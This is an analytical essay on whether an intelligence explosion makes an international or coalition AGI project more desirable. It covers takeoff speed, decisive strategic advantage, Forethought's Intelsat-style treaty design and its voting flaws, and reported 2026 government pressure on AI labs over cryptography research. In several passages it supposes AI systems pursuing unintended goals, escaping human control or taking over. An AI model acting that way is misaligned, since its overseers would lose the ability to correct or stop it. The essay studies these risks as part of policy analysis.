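# Would an Intelligence Explosion Make an International AGI Project More Desirable?

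## What an intelligence explosion is, and who might build AGI

An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. The idea dates from the 1960s. More recently, some researchers have argued that if progress could become that fast, whoever achieves it first might gain power over everyone else, so several governments should build the technology together instead of leaving it to one government or company. Others accept the premise but would still prefer that regulated companies or a single government build it, or that nobody does.

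Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks people do, at any level of expertise and at lower cost. This definition comes from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets a lower bar, defining AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. People sometimes disagree about whether AGI is close only because they define it differently.

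Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, and large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive tasks. To give a sense of the scale, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. (The date keeps the experts from simply building a superintelligence and handing it the problem.)

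### From Good's machine to automated research

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Many writers end the quotation there, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, include the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Even so, Good's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends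 on building such a machine early.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later divided the argument into three premises: people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human; AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after; and superintelligence will follow soon after that. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, a lack of motivation, or active prevention. He thinks nothing internal to AI can rule out such defeaters, and an agreement among governments not to go ahead would be one.

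Chalmers also distinguishes machines that become more intelligent from machines that only run faster. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. The example illustrates how faster computers speed up the design of still faster ones, but it is not a forecast, because physical limits would eventually stop the doublings.

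Good's explosion begins with a machine that outdoes everyone at everything, but authors today usually think it needs only AI that can take over the work of AI researchers. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops that could follow: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or use robots to build more chips and chip factories. If the software loop is strong enough by itself, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data make AI more capable without new chips. Forethought expects this loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and a new model takes months to train, while a new chip factory takes years to build. A software explosion would also concentrate power the most, in whoever owns the chips and the algorithms. An explosion that also needed new chips and factories would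 involve the countries and firms that make them.

Whether a feedback loop leads to an explosion depends on how much extra progress comes from extra research effort. If doubling the effort more than doubles the progress, each doubling arrives sooner than the last, and progress accelerates. If it less than doubles the progress, progress jumps when AI takes over the research and then slows, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI's ability to find them.

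The usual measure of that output is effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A developer who learns to train an equally good model with half the computation has in effect doubled its chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down. In a software intelligence explosion, only the factor for algorithms would need to change.

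Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, which is separate from how soon it reaches human level. AGI could arrive next year and take decades to become superintelligence, or arrive in 2060 and take a month. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an explainer for newcomers, illustrates a slow takeoff with a gap of fifty years, during which people could work alongside the machines as equals, test and reprogram them, and build institutions for cooperation. In a very fast takeoff, people would have no time to build new institutions and would have to rely on existing ones.

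### Why it might matter who is first

A project's lead is how many months or years it is ahead of its nearest rival, and how much that lead matters depends on takeoff speed. If a project has a six-month lead and takeoff lasts ten years, its rival has nearly the same technology throughout. If takeoff lasts only three months, the project has superintelligence before its rival has AGI.

The front-runner might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in chapter 5 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he also discusses international collaboration. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that such an advantage depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice now.

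In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) led an online discussion of the chapter in which readers considered whether anyone has ever had such an advantage. One proposed the United States just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. KatjaGrace observed that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it would have found domination much harder. Similarly, the same technical lead in AI may be decisive for a superpower but not for a company.

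Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes what a decisive advantage from superintelligence could look like. The first project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative. Whether it could happen would depend on how fast progress was, how long it lasted, how well the project could manage without chips or other inputs from outsiders, and how good its security was. Anyone who stole the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would have the model itself, which could wipe out a lead of any length.

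### Four ways to build AGI

Regulated companies are private developers that work under national law and oversight. Shareholders own them, and the chief executive and the board run them. According to Forethought's note on world government, either the chief executive or the board would by default control a privately built AGI, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or just ignore it. The company's home government can stop it, because the government has far more force, can monitor the company, and can take control or threaten to. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who joined the 2014 discussion, thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing the world's resources unpunished. These checks all depend on the government noticing in time.

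In a national project, one government owns or directs the development of AGI, possibly through a partnership with private firms. Within the country, only the ordinary checks on a government, such as courts, legislatures and elections, can stop the project. Other countries can threaten war or withhold essential parts of the semiconductor supply chain. Even the United States is vulnerable to losing these supplies, because it depends on the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan and on ASML in the Netherlands, which makes machines that chipmakers need. Withholding supplies no longer works once the project has all the chips it needs.

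An international project is one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. One of the two kinds is a coalition project, which belongs to a limited group of governments, usually democracies led by the United States. In the design that Forethought prefers, countries and private investors hold the equity but only countries vote, and the project pays one or more existing AI companies to develop AGI. The United States has a narrow majority of the votes, enough for everyday decisions but not for the most important ones. The leaders of every founding member have access to kill switches for the data centres, so that the allies could shut the project down if the United States tried to take it over.

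A global project would be open to all states, including China, and would belong to all its members. Who could give it orders would depend on the voting rule, and each rule would favour some members. Forethought calculates in its note on world government that under one country, one vote, about a hundred smaller countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. If the project answered to the United Nations Security Council instead, any of the five permanent members could veto an order to halt it as well as an order to proceed, so the veto would not make the project easy to stop.

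The four forms can turn into one another. Forethought expects that if a company came close to AGI first, its government would step in and hastily set up a national project without allies.

### Precedents, and who builds frontier AI now

The Manhattan Project is one of three historical projects that serve as models in this debate. The United States led it during the Second World War, and it produced the first nuclear weapons. According to Argonne National Laboratory, it grew to more than 130,000 people and cost two billion dollars. Britain reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every facility, as Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended with the first successful Soviet test in 1949.

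CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started in 1954 with twelve member states, and CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25. Each member sends two delegates to a council, which is CERN's highest authority. The council appoints the director-general, who manages the laboratory, according to CERN's *Our Governance*.

Intelsat was an international organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Its members provided the capital, and outside companies competed for contracts to develop the technology.

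Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that people will probably use AGI mostly for commercial purposes, not for war or pure science, so Intelsat should be considered as a model alongside the Manhattan Project and CERN, which earlier authors had usually preferred. The three also fit different forms of development. The Manhattan Project was close to a national project with foreign help. Intelsat began as a coalition project under American leadership. CERN shows that many governments can run a laboratory together, but none of them feared what it would produce.

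As of December 2026, companies develop frontier AI. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and China's leading developers are also companies. Governments are involved to differing degrees as regulators, customers and testers. By contrast, Forethought notes that in the early 1960s the American government had a monopoly on satellite launchers and had developed much of the technology itself. No government or international body is publicly known to run a frontier AI project, though a secret one is possible. Three of the four forms therefore apparently exist only as proposals, so any comparison is between untested designs and companies whose faults are already visible.

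In its note on world government, Forethought says it is arguing only that certain features, including multilateral control, become more desirable if one takes seriously the chance that the first AGI project would end up governing the world, not that they are desirable all things considered. The same distinction applies to how an intelligence explosion affects the case for an international project. Let A be the advantage of an international project over some alternative if there is an intelligence explosion, and B its advantage over the same alternative if there is none. Either can be negative. If the probability of an explosion is p, the expected advantage is pA + (1 − p)B, which rises with p whenever A is greater than B. For example, if A is −1 and B is −3, a higher p improves the case for the international project, but the alternative remains better at every value of p.

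The result can also depend on the alternative. An explosion might strengthen the case for an international project compared with regulated companies, but weaken it compared with a national project or with building nothing for now. The question is whether a higher probability of an intelligence explosion raises the value of an international project relative to these alternatives.

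## The argument for a coalition of governments

In the Forethought note *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that if an intelligence explosion could put one project in charge of the world, that project should have a form that suits political power. They therefore conclude that a coalition of democratic countries would be a better developer of the first AGI than a company, a single government or all countries together.

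William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, call these implications "weakly held" and do not claim that such a project would be best overall. They also consider other outcomes: progress might hit bottlenecks while competitors catch up, AI with the wrong goals might take over, society might gradually go wrong, or countries might coordinate well. They think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but give no probability for it or for a world government following from it. MacAskill may have been more confident soon afterwards, since the description of a podcast interview he recorded in February 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, lists among its topics why a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single actor.

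### How an AGI project could become a world government

The argument begins with alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Even if developers can do this, someone must decide what those goals are. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the first AGI project to write them into a constitution or model specification, a document that describes how the AI should behave. No such document can cover every case, and the project will sometimes want to change it. The most obvious solution is to let the project's governing board settle unclear cases and approve changes. The board would then control the AGI and the later systems the project builds.

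A LessWrong reader, replying to Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, rejected this premise, arguing that AGI leads to AI takeover even if alignment works. People who command a superintelligence could soon raise themselves to its level, and would then no longer be human rulers in any ordinary sense. If they instead built an AI that prevented anyone from overthrowing human rule, that AI would be the real ruler. The reader may be right about the eventual outcome, but the board would still choose the initial goals, which could affect everything that comes later.

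The second premise is that a large enough explosion would turn AGI into superintelligence so quickly that the project gained a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill and Hadshar add the condition "unless quickly checked by other actors", and much of the rest of the argument depends on it. The project is a de facto world government if other governments can't stop it, and otherwise just a powerful organisation.

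After an intelligence explosion, the project that started it would decide what happened to everyone else. It could publish its model weights or hand them to political leaders, but either would be the project's own choice. In this sense an explosion centralises power whether a well-meaning company, an elected government or a dictatorship starts it. The objection that nobody should have that much power therefore applies equally to all three, and doesn't help decide who should have it.

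This is a good reply to someone who opposes a coalition project because it would concentrate power but doesn't object to a company or a single government racing ahead. It works only if somebody is going to start an intelligence explosion and rivals can't keep up with the front-runner. If several projects could stay level, merging them might create the concentration of power that everyone wanted to avoid. The reply also fails if governments could prevent the explosion, because then nobody would need to hold that power.

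One forum reader, damc4, wanted to avoid a single holder in another way, by training AI on many small computers owned by many people. The reader conceded that this might not be possible now, but pointed out that human science is already decentralised. Even if it were possible, the participants would still need a procedure for choosing the AI's goals. A group that later gathered more chips could also run its own intelligence explosion using what the others had built.

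The last premise is that political power needs political institutions. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that corporate governance was not designed or tested for controlling political power. If a company became a de facto world government and its chief executive did not take over, its largest shareholders, probably a small fraction of society, would rule. Democracy, by contrast, is the best approach to political power that people have tried, and it gives governments more legitimacy.

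But damc4 replied that no one has tried democracy when elected officials could seize so much power so quickly. Officials in charge of AGI might use it to benefit some of their own group, just as company executives might.

This objection weakens the contrast between companies and governments, because neither has faced the situation. But elections, courts and term limits exist to restrain rulers who want to keep power, and companies have few comparable restraints.

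### Checks from outside and from inside

MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is the least likely of the candidates to end up ruling the world, because its home government can restrain it. A national project faces only foreign threats. A coalition would face the weakest outside checks, because it would have more military and economic power than any one member, might contain the whole semiconductor supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside.

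They still prefer the coalition because if one member government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. They illustrate this with what they call a very simplified model, in which the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses at any given time. If one leader controls the project, there is a 20% chance that the leader will try to make it autocratic. If the leaders of *n* countries would have to cooperate to do so, the chance is 0.2ⁿ, which is 4% for two countries, 0.8% for three and 0.16% for four.

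In this model, *n* is the number of countries needed for a takeover, not the number of coalition members. If one member can command the AI alone, *n* is 1 regardless of the coalition's size, so the benefit depends on the voting rules and safeguards.

The multiplication also assumes that leaders become authoritarian independently of one another. Ebenezer Dukakis, another forum reader, doubted this because people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with compatriots of a different ideology, so a single faction could try to control the project by winning elections in every member country. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some common cause, such as an international political movement, makes all the leaders authoritarian, while each leader's overall chance stays at 20%. The chance that four of them are authoritarian together is then about 5.1%, more than thirty times the original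 0.16%, and adding a fifth country would lower it only to about 5.0%.

That is still about a quarter of the risk under one leader. But 20% is the chance that a leader tries, and courts or legislators might stop the attempt in a national project. The model also leaves out people inside the project, such as a manager or engineer who secretly changes whom the AI obeys. Adding member governments would help against that only if they could inspect the work.

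### Can a government restrain an AI company?

Events in late 2026 offer some evidence about whether a home government can restrain a company. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the New York Times identified the target as elliptic curve cryptography, which secures web browsing, messages and banking apps. Anthropic had reportedly known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI reproduced the finding in November.

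On December 3, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The NSA also wanted a small team to do any further work in close coordination with it (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

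Accounts of what happened next conflict. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. Faisal dates this to mid-November, but it is unclear whether Chen was responding to the NSA. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. It describes consulting closely with the government about what to disclose and when, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

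*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, but it was unclear whether all of them had done so. The next day, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the work. On December 8, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

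If Reuters is right, three leading companies stopped a line of research without a new law requiring it. In June, the administration had already asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's involvement to "a secret regulatory regime".

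This supports the claim that governments have leverage over companies, but the case was an easy one. The government knew about the weaknesses because the companies reported them, whereas a chief executive who wanted to seize power would try to hide the relevant work. An AI company also probably gives up far less by stopping cryptography research than by stopping the automation of AI research, on which its lead may depend. There was also time to talk, since VandeHei dates the private conversations to the summer, while a fast software explosion might be over in less time than that.

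By December 7 the NSA was considering firmer controls, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The possible rules include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Constantin reports that the government might also see findings first. Geller's *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026) reports that industry and independent experts insisted research controls would hurt national security.

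Clearances and early government access would make this part of a company's research more like a national project. That fits MacAskill and Hadshar's expectation that a government would step in before a private company got very far with AGI. It also somewhat supports their worry about haste, since officials were apparently working out the rules after the discovery.

### The cost of weak outside checks

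A coalition's internal checks mainly protect against one person or government capturing the project. They do much less to protect people outside the coalition, whom the members could dominate through votes that follow the project's rules. Outside checks protect those people and offer a second chance if the internal checks fail, but outsiders would find a coalition harder to stop than any other form of project.

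Some of the lost outside checks would become internal checks. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold chip-making machines from an American project, and as a coalition member it could still do so while also having a say in decisions. The coalition might also lack part of the supply chain. MacAskill and Hadshar list the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia as likely members, but not Taiwan, where TSMC is based. China, however, would have fewer countries to turn to for help against the project than if the United States were acting alone.

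An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that after an intelligence explosion a company has a 20% chance of dominating the world, because its government would usually stop it, and a 60% chance of becoming an autocracy if it does dominate. The risk of an autocratic world government is then 12%. Suppose a coalition has a 60% chance of dominating, because hardly anyone could stop it, but only a 5% chance of becoming an autocracy if it does. The risk is then 3%, a quarter as high.

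Now suppose that domination without autocracy is a fraction *h* as bad as autocracy. The expected harm is 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.4*h*) for the company and 0.6 × (0.05 + 0.95*h*) for the coalition. The two are equal when *h* is about 0.18. So if rule by a group of foreign democracies is more than about 18% as bad as autocracy, the company has the lower expected harm, even though it is far more likely to produce a dictator if it dominates.

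These numbers make the company look better than it should, because a government that stops it might take over its AGI and dominate the world instead. Outside checks also tend to be temporary. Threats to withhold chips stop working at some point, and so do threats of war if superintelligence can disarm the other side. Internal checks could last longer if the developers build them into the AI, so that it refuses orders the members have not properly approved. That would require reliable alignment, and the members would have to agree on the rules before the AI became too powerful for them to correct.

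Countries outside the coalition might act while they still had leverage. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the prospect of world government could lead these countries to steal model weights, take shortcuts on safety in their own projects, or launch physical attacks. They recommend giving non-members major benefits and credible reassurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty. Such reassurances are hard to make credible, because outsiders know in advance that a project nobody can stop can break its promises. Sharing benefits early would help more than promising them for later, because countries could at least keep what they had already received.

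### Democracies or all countries?

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a global project, although giving every country a share in control would seem to solve the problem of outsiders. Their least controversial reason is that a global project probably wouldn't happen, because the United States would have to give up a lot of power. Pushing hard for one might even make any multilateral project less likely and leave the United States to proceed alone. This is a reason not to campaign for a global project, but it doesn't show that one would be worse if countries agreed to it.

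They also argue that a global project might increase the risk of authoritarianism. In a survey of citizens of 24 countries, 64% thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, the figure was 31%.

The survey supports less than it appears to, because it gives no information about the authoritarian states that a global project would have to include. MacAskill and Hadshar list 22 of the 24 countries, all 22 of which hold multiparty elections. China and Russia are not listed. The two missing countries are presumably the United States and Australia, since both are in the group of likely members but neither is listed. The comparison is therefore largely between some richer democracies and a wider set of countries with elections.

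The 64% figure could also depend heavily on the method of averaging, which MacAskill and Hadshar don't explain. Weighting the 24 countries by population would give India alone about two fifths of the total weight. Governments rather than citizens would also run the project, and a government can be more or less authoritarian than its citizens' answers suggest. The better argument for excluding authoritarian states is that their leaders already rule without effective checks and would bring that way of governing into the project. However, giving China a veto could make it harder for an American president to take over the project, whatever China's own form of government.

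MacAskill and Hadshar also compare how many people the project would represent. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people adds only one more. They care about this because they want the people in charge to hold diverse moral views and compromise between them. Diversity also makes it more likely that at least some of those people are thoughtful.

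Counting in orders of magnitude makes sense if each new person adds less diversity than the last, because most views already have someone to represent them. It makes much less sense as a measure of fairness. The eight likely members have about 750 million people, and a global project would add more than seven billion. If each person's claim to a say counts equally, the second step is nearly ten times as large as the first. A coalition of rich countries could also lack most of the views found in Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, even if it included many people.

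Another limitation of the comparison is that it favours a coalition over a national project only to the extent that the national project might become an autocracy. Counted the same way, a democratic American project represents about 340 million people. Expanding it to the eight-country coalition adds only about a third of an order of magnitude, less than expanding the coalition to the whole world would add.

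The risk of autocracy matters a lot on this measure. If the coalition were almost certain to stay democratic, including everyone would be worth a risk of autocracy of up to about 10%, because it would add one order of magnitude, and one ruler and eight billion people are about ten orders of magnitude apart. If global membership added more risk than that, the coalition would be better.

MacAskill and Hadshar also point out that most beings who matter morally are future people, animals or digital minds, and that neither kind of project would represent them. That is a weak reason to leave out people alive now. The step from one ruler to a coalition would also look small if we measured it by the share of all these beings who have a say.

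### Benefits, costs and the probability of an explosion

The case for a coalition over a national project can be put as a formula:

V = d × r − C

Here *d* is the probability that the first AGI project comes to dominate the world, and *r* is how many percentage points less likely a dominant project is to be autocratic if it belongs to a coalition. *C* measures the downsides of choosing a coalition, in units that are each as bad as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of an autocratic world government. For simplicity, the formula treats both kinds of project as equally likely to dominate.

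MacAskill and Hadshar's figures for one leader and four leaders would make *r* almost 20. Including the 5% chance of a common cause lowers it to about 15. If *d* is 10% and the coalition's drawbacks total 1 unit, V is 0.1 × 15 − 1 = 0.5, so the coalition is slightly better. If *d* is 5%, V is −0.25 and the national project is better. The two are equal when *d* is about 6.7%. A small chance of world domination can therefore be enough to favor the coalition, provided its drawbacks are small.

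A coalition would make decisions more slowly, give spies more places to steal the model weights, and remove whatever safety comes from having several independent projects. Delays might also shrink its lead, leaving it less time to pause and make its AI safer. In an ordinary technology programme such problems waste money, but during an intelligence explosion a month's delay in approving a safety measure could take up a large part of the takeoff, and a mistake in one generation of AI could pass to the next before anyone noticed.

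The formula then needs different costs for different cases. Let *p* be the probability of an explosion, and *s* the chance that an explosion leads to world domination, so that *d* is *p* × *s*. Let *c₁* be the coalition's cost if there is an explosion, and *c₀* its cost if there is none. Then:

V = p × (s × r − c₁) − (1 − p) × c₀

Suppose *s* is 50%, *r* is 15 and *c₀* is 1. The results for two probabilities of an explosion are:

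| Cost of a coalition during an explosion (*c₁*) | V if *p* is 20% | V if *p* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | −1.3 | −1.6 |

When the cost is the same with or without an intelligence explosion, doubling the probability of an explosion makes the coalition much more attractive. At a cost of 5, doubling it makes the coalition a better choice than the national project. At a cost of 10, the coalition is worse to begin with and gets worse as an explosion becomes more likely. With these numbers, a more likely explosion strengthens the case for the coalition only if the cost is below 8.5, which is equivalent to the coalition raising the chance of an equally bad disaster, such as AI escaping human control, by 8.5 percentage points.

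MacAskill and Hadshar implicitly assume that the downside is below this kind of threshold. They think that project designs differ more in how likely they are to become autocracies than in how well they avoid misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. They give no evidence for this, but they acknowledge that pushing for government-led development could increase the risk of an AI takeover if governments handle that risk less competently than companies. A coalition would probably hire much the same engineers as a national project, so any difference would have to come from how its members supervise the engineers and how quickly the members could agree to stop.

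## How a coalition project could be governed

The most detailed design for a coalition project is MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", published with a draft treaty in January 2026. As Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains, the core idea is to give other countries influence over only a few important decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. That should make the project easier for the United States to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

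MacAskill doesn't plan to take this research further. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he writes that he has become more hesitant about the idea because he now thinks it more likely that a software intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. So his support for a coalition depends partly on how big an explosion he expects.

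### The design

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members.

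Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, though the draft treaty would let a member use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model if the project approves and can verify that the model isn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project would pay the companies it hired, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

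Larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this because a project far ahead of its rivals could pause without losing its lead. He expects AI systems to do most of the work of making AI safe, so he values an extra month after they can do that work more than an extra month before.

Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The founders would share the kill switches, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they did no unauthorised frontier training and did not attack members. Countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that were not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

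The treaty is explicitly temporary. Its members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

### Who could pass or block a decision

Votes are allocated according to equity, of which the United States gets 52% and the eight other founders get 15% between them. The project reserves 10% for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population, and sells the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

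Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States can pass or block alone. In Forethought's main description of the plan, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include choosing the contractor, limiting what the AI's constitution may contain, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

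If all equity counts towards the total, the United States needs another 14⅔ percentage points to reach two thirds. The other eight founders have 15, so the nine together can pass a major decision with a third of a point to spare, even if every other shareholder objects. If a founder with more than a third of a point dissents, the rest need votes from other shareholders. Even with all of those shareholders' votes, the United States would have 85% but still need five of the eight other founders to agree, so any four founders can block a major decision. The United States can also block one by itself, because everyone else together has only 48%.

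However, it is unclear whether all equity counts toward the vote total. The proposal doesn't specify whether the non-voting equity of companies and individuals is excluded. If it is, and they own *x*% of the equity, the American share of the votes is 52/(100 − *x*), which is more than two thirds once *x* is above 22. Equity that nobody has bought yet might also be excluded, in which case the United States could have more than two thirds of the votes on the first day. It is also unclear whether all of the reserved 10% carries votes, because some of it goes to countries that aren't members, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

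| Equity left out of the count | Votes remaining | US share | Two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Half of the 23 points for sale | 88.5 | 58.8% | No |
| All 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| All 23 points and the reserved 10 | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

In the last two cases, only the founders' rule restrains the United States, but the draft treaty omits that rule and requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. The United States might therefore be able to amend the treaty alone. Without breaking any rule, it could remove the provision that the AI must not be loyal to any single country, then order the contractor to retrain the AI.

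This is probably an oversight in a rough draft, and the founders could fix it with one sentence. But it matters more than most drafting errors, because the rules on major decisions are most of what the other founders get for joining.

Board seats are another weak point, because a country needs more than 1% of the investment to have one. If every country were in good standing, India would receive about 0.9% of the equity from the reserve and would have to buy more to get a seat. If the smaller founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have roughly 0.2%, so even a founding member might have no seat.

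### What happened at Intelsat

The countries that founded Intelsat in 1964 used a voting rule that avoids the problem with the total. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the treaty, which gave the United States 61% of the votes. (Forethought gives 60.1%, but the treaty's shares add up to 100 only with 61.) On fourteen kinds of decision, the countries in favour needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member had, so the United States always needed allies, however the total changed. Even Britain's support was not enough, because it had only 8.4%.

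The treaty also protected American control. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% in total, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 83% of its initial 61%, or about 50.6%.

President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in 1961, partly because it was losing the space race and wanted a quick success. In 1962, Congress created Comsat, a private company under government influence. Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat and also managed the system for all members. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. According to ESA's *28 June*, three satellites covered the whole world by 1 July 1969, 19 days before the first moon landing.

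*Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025) gives a former Comsat and Intelsat employee's account of an early dispute. NASA offered to pay for an interim satellite to support its crewed missions. The Swiss representative objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use. After a heated discussion in which the Americans had to argue for their proposal, the members agreed to build NASA's satellite first.

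Pelton also reports that Intelsat's yearly charge for a telephone circuit fell from $64,000 to $10,000 by the early 1980s. Many of the national telephone monopolies that owned Intelsat kept the savings instead of lowering their customers' bills. If an AGI project paid its profits to governments, they could likewise keep the money instead of passing it on to their citizens.

Intelsat's first treaty was temporary, like the one MacAskill proposes. The members hoped to replace it by January 1970, but the new treaty took effect only in February 1973, and the old terms applied until then. In an interview for the COMSAT History Project, a participant recalled that there were about 69 members by the time of the negotiations, and that they wanted an international organisation that the United States did not dominate. The participant thought this was one reason the talks took so long.

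The new treaty (available from the Aerospace Corporation, 2021) capped any one governor's votes at 40% and divided the excess equally among the others. A decision could pass with two thirds of the votes, if at least four governors supported it, or with the support of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes those three had. The United States and two allies could therefore no longer block something that everyone else wanted. MacAskill's design lacks this second route, so the American veto is absolute.

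By 1996 Comsat's investment share had fallen to 19%, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. By then Intelsat also had private competitors, which President Reagan had permitted in 1984. Fibre-optic cables took over much of its telephone traffic. Intelsat became a private company in July 2001, and SES, a satellite company in Luxembourg, bought it in July 2025 (SES 2025).

Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share control of an important technology that it could have developed alone. It also shows that the partners can move quickly, since they negotiated the first treaty in two years and achieved global satellite coverage in five more. It is weaker evidence that a temporary treaty will lead to a fairer one. According to Forethought, all sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the United States took control early and accepted less influence later.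 An intelligence explosion could instead make the lead grow, which would give the United States less reason to give up votes in the second treaty and leave its partners with less bargaining power.

The five-year deadline has a similar weakness. If takeoff lasted a few months, the founders could still be using the temporary rules when they decided how to use a superintelligence. They could avoid this by tying the deadline to the AI's capabilities and requiring the project to pause until they have a new treaty. The member with the most votes would have to agree to that in advance.

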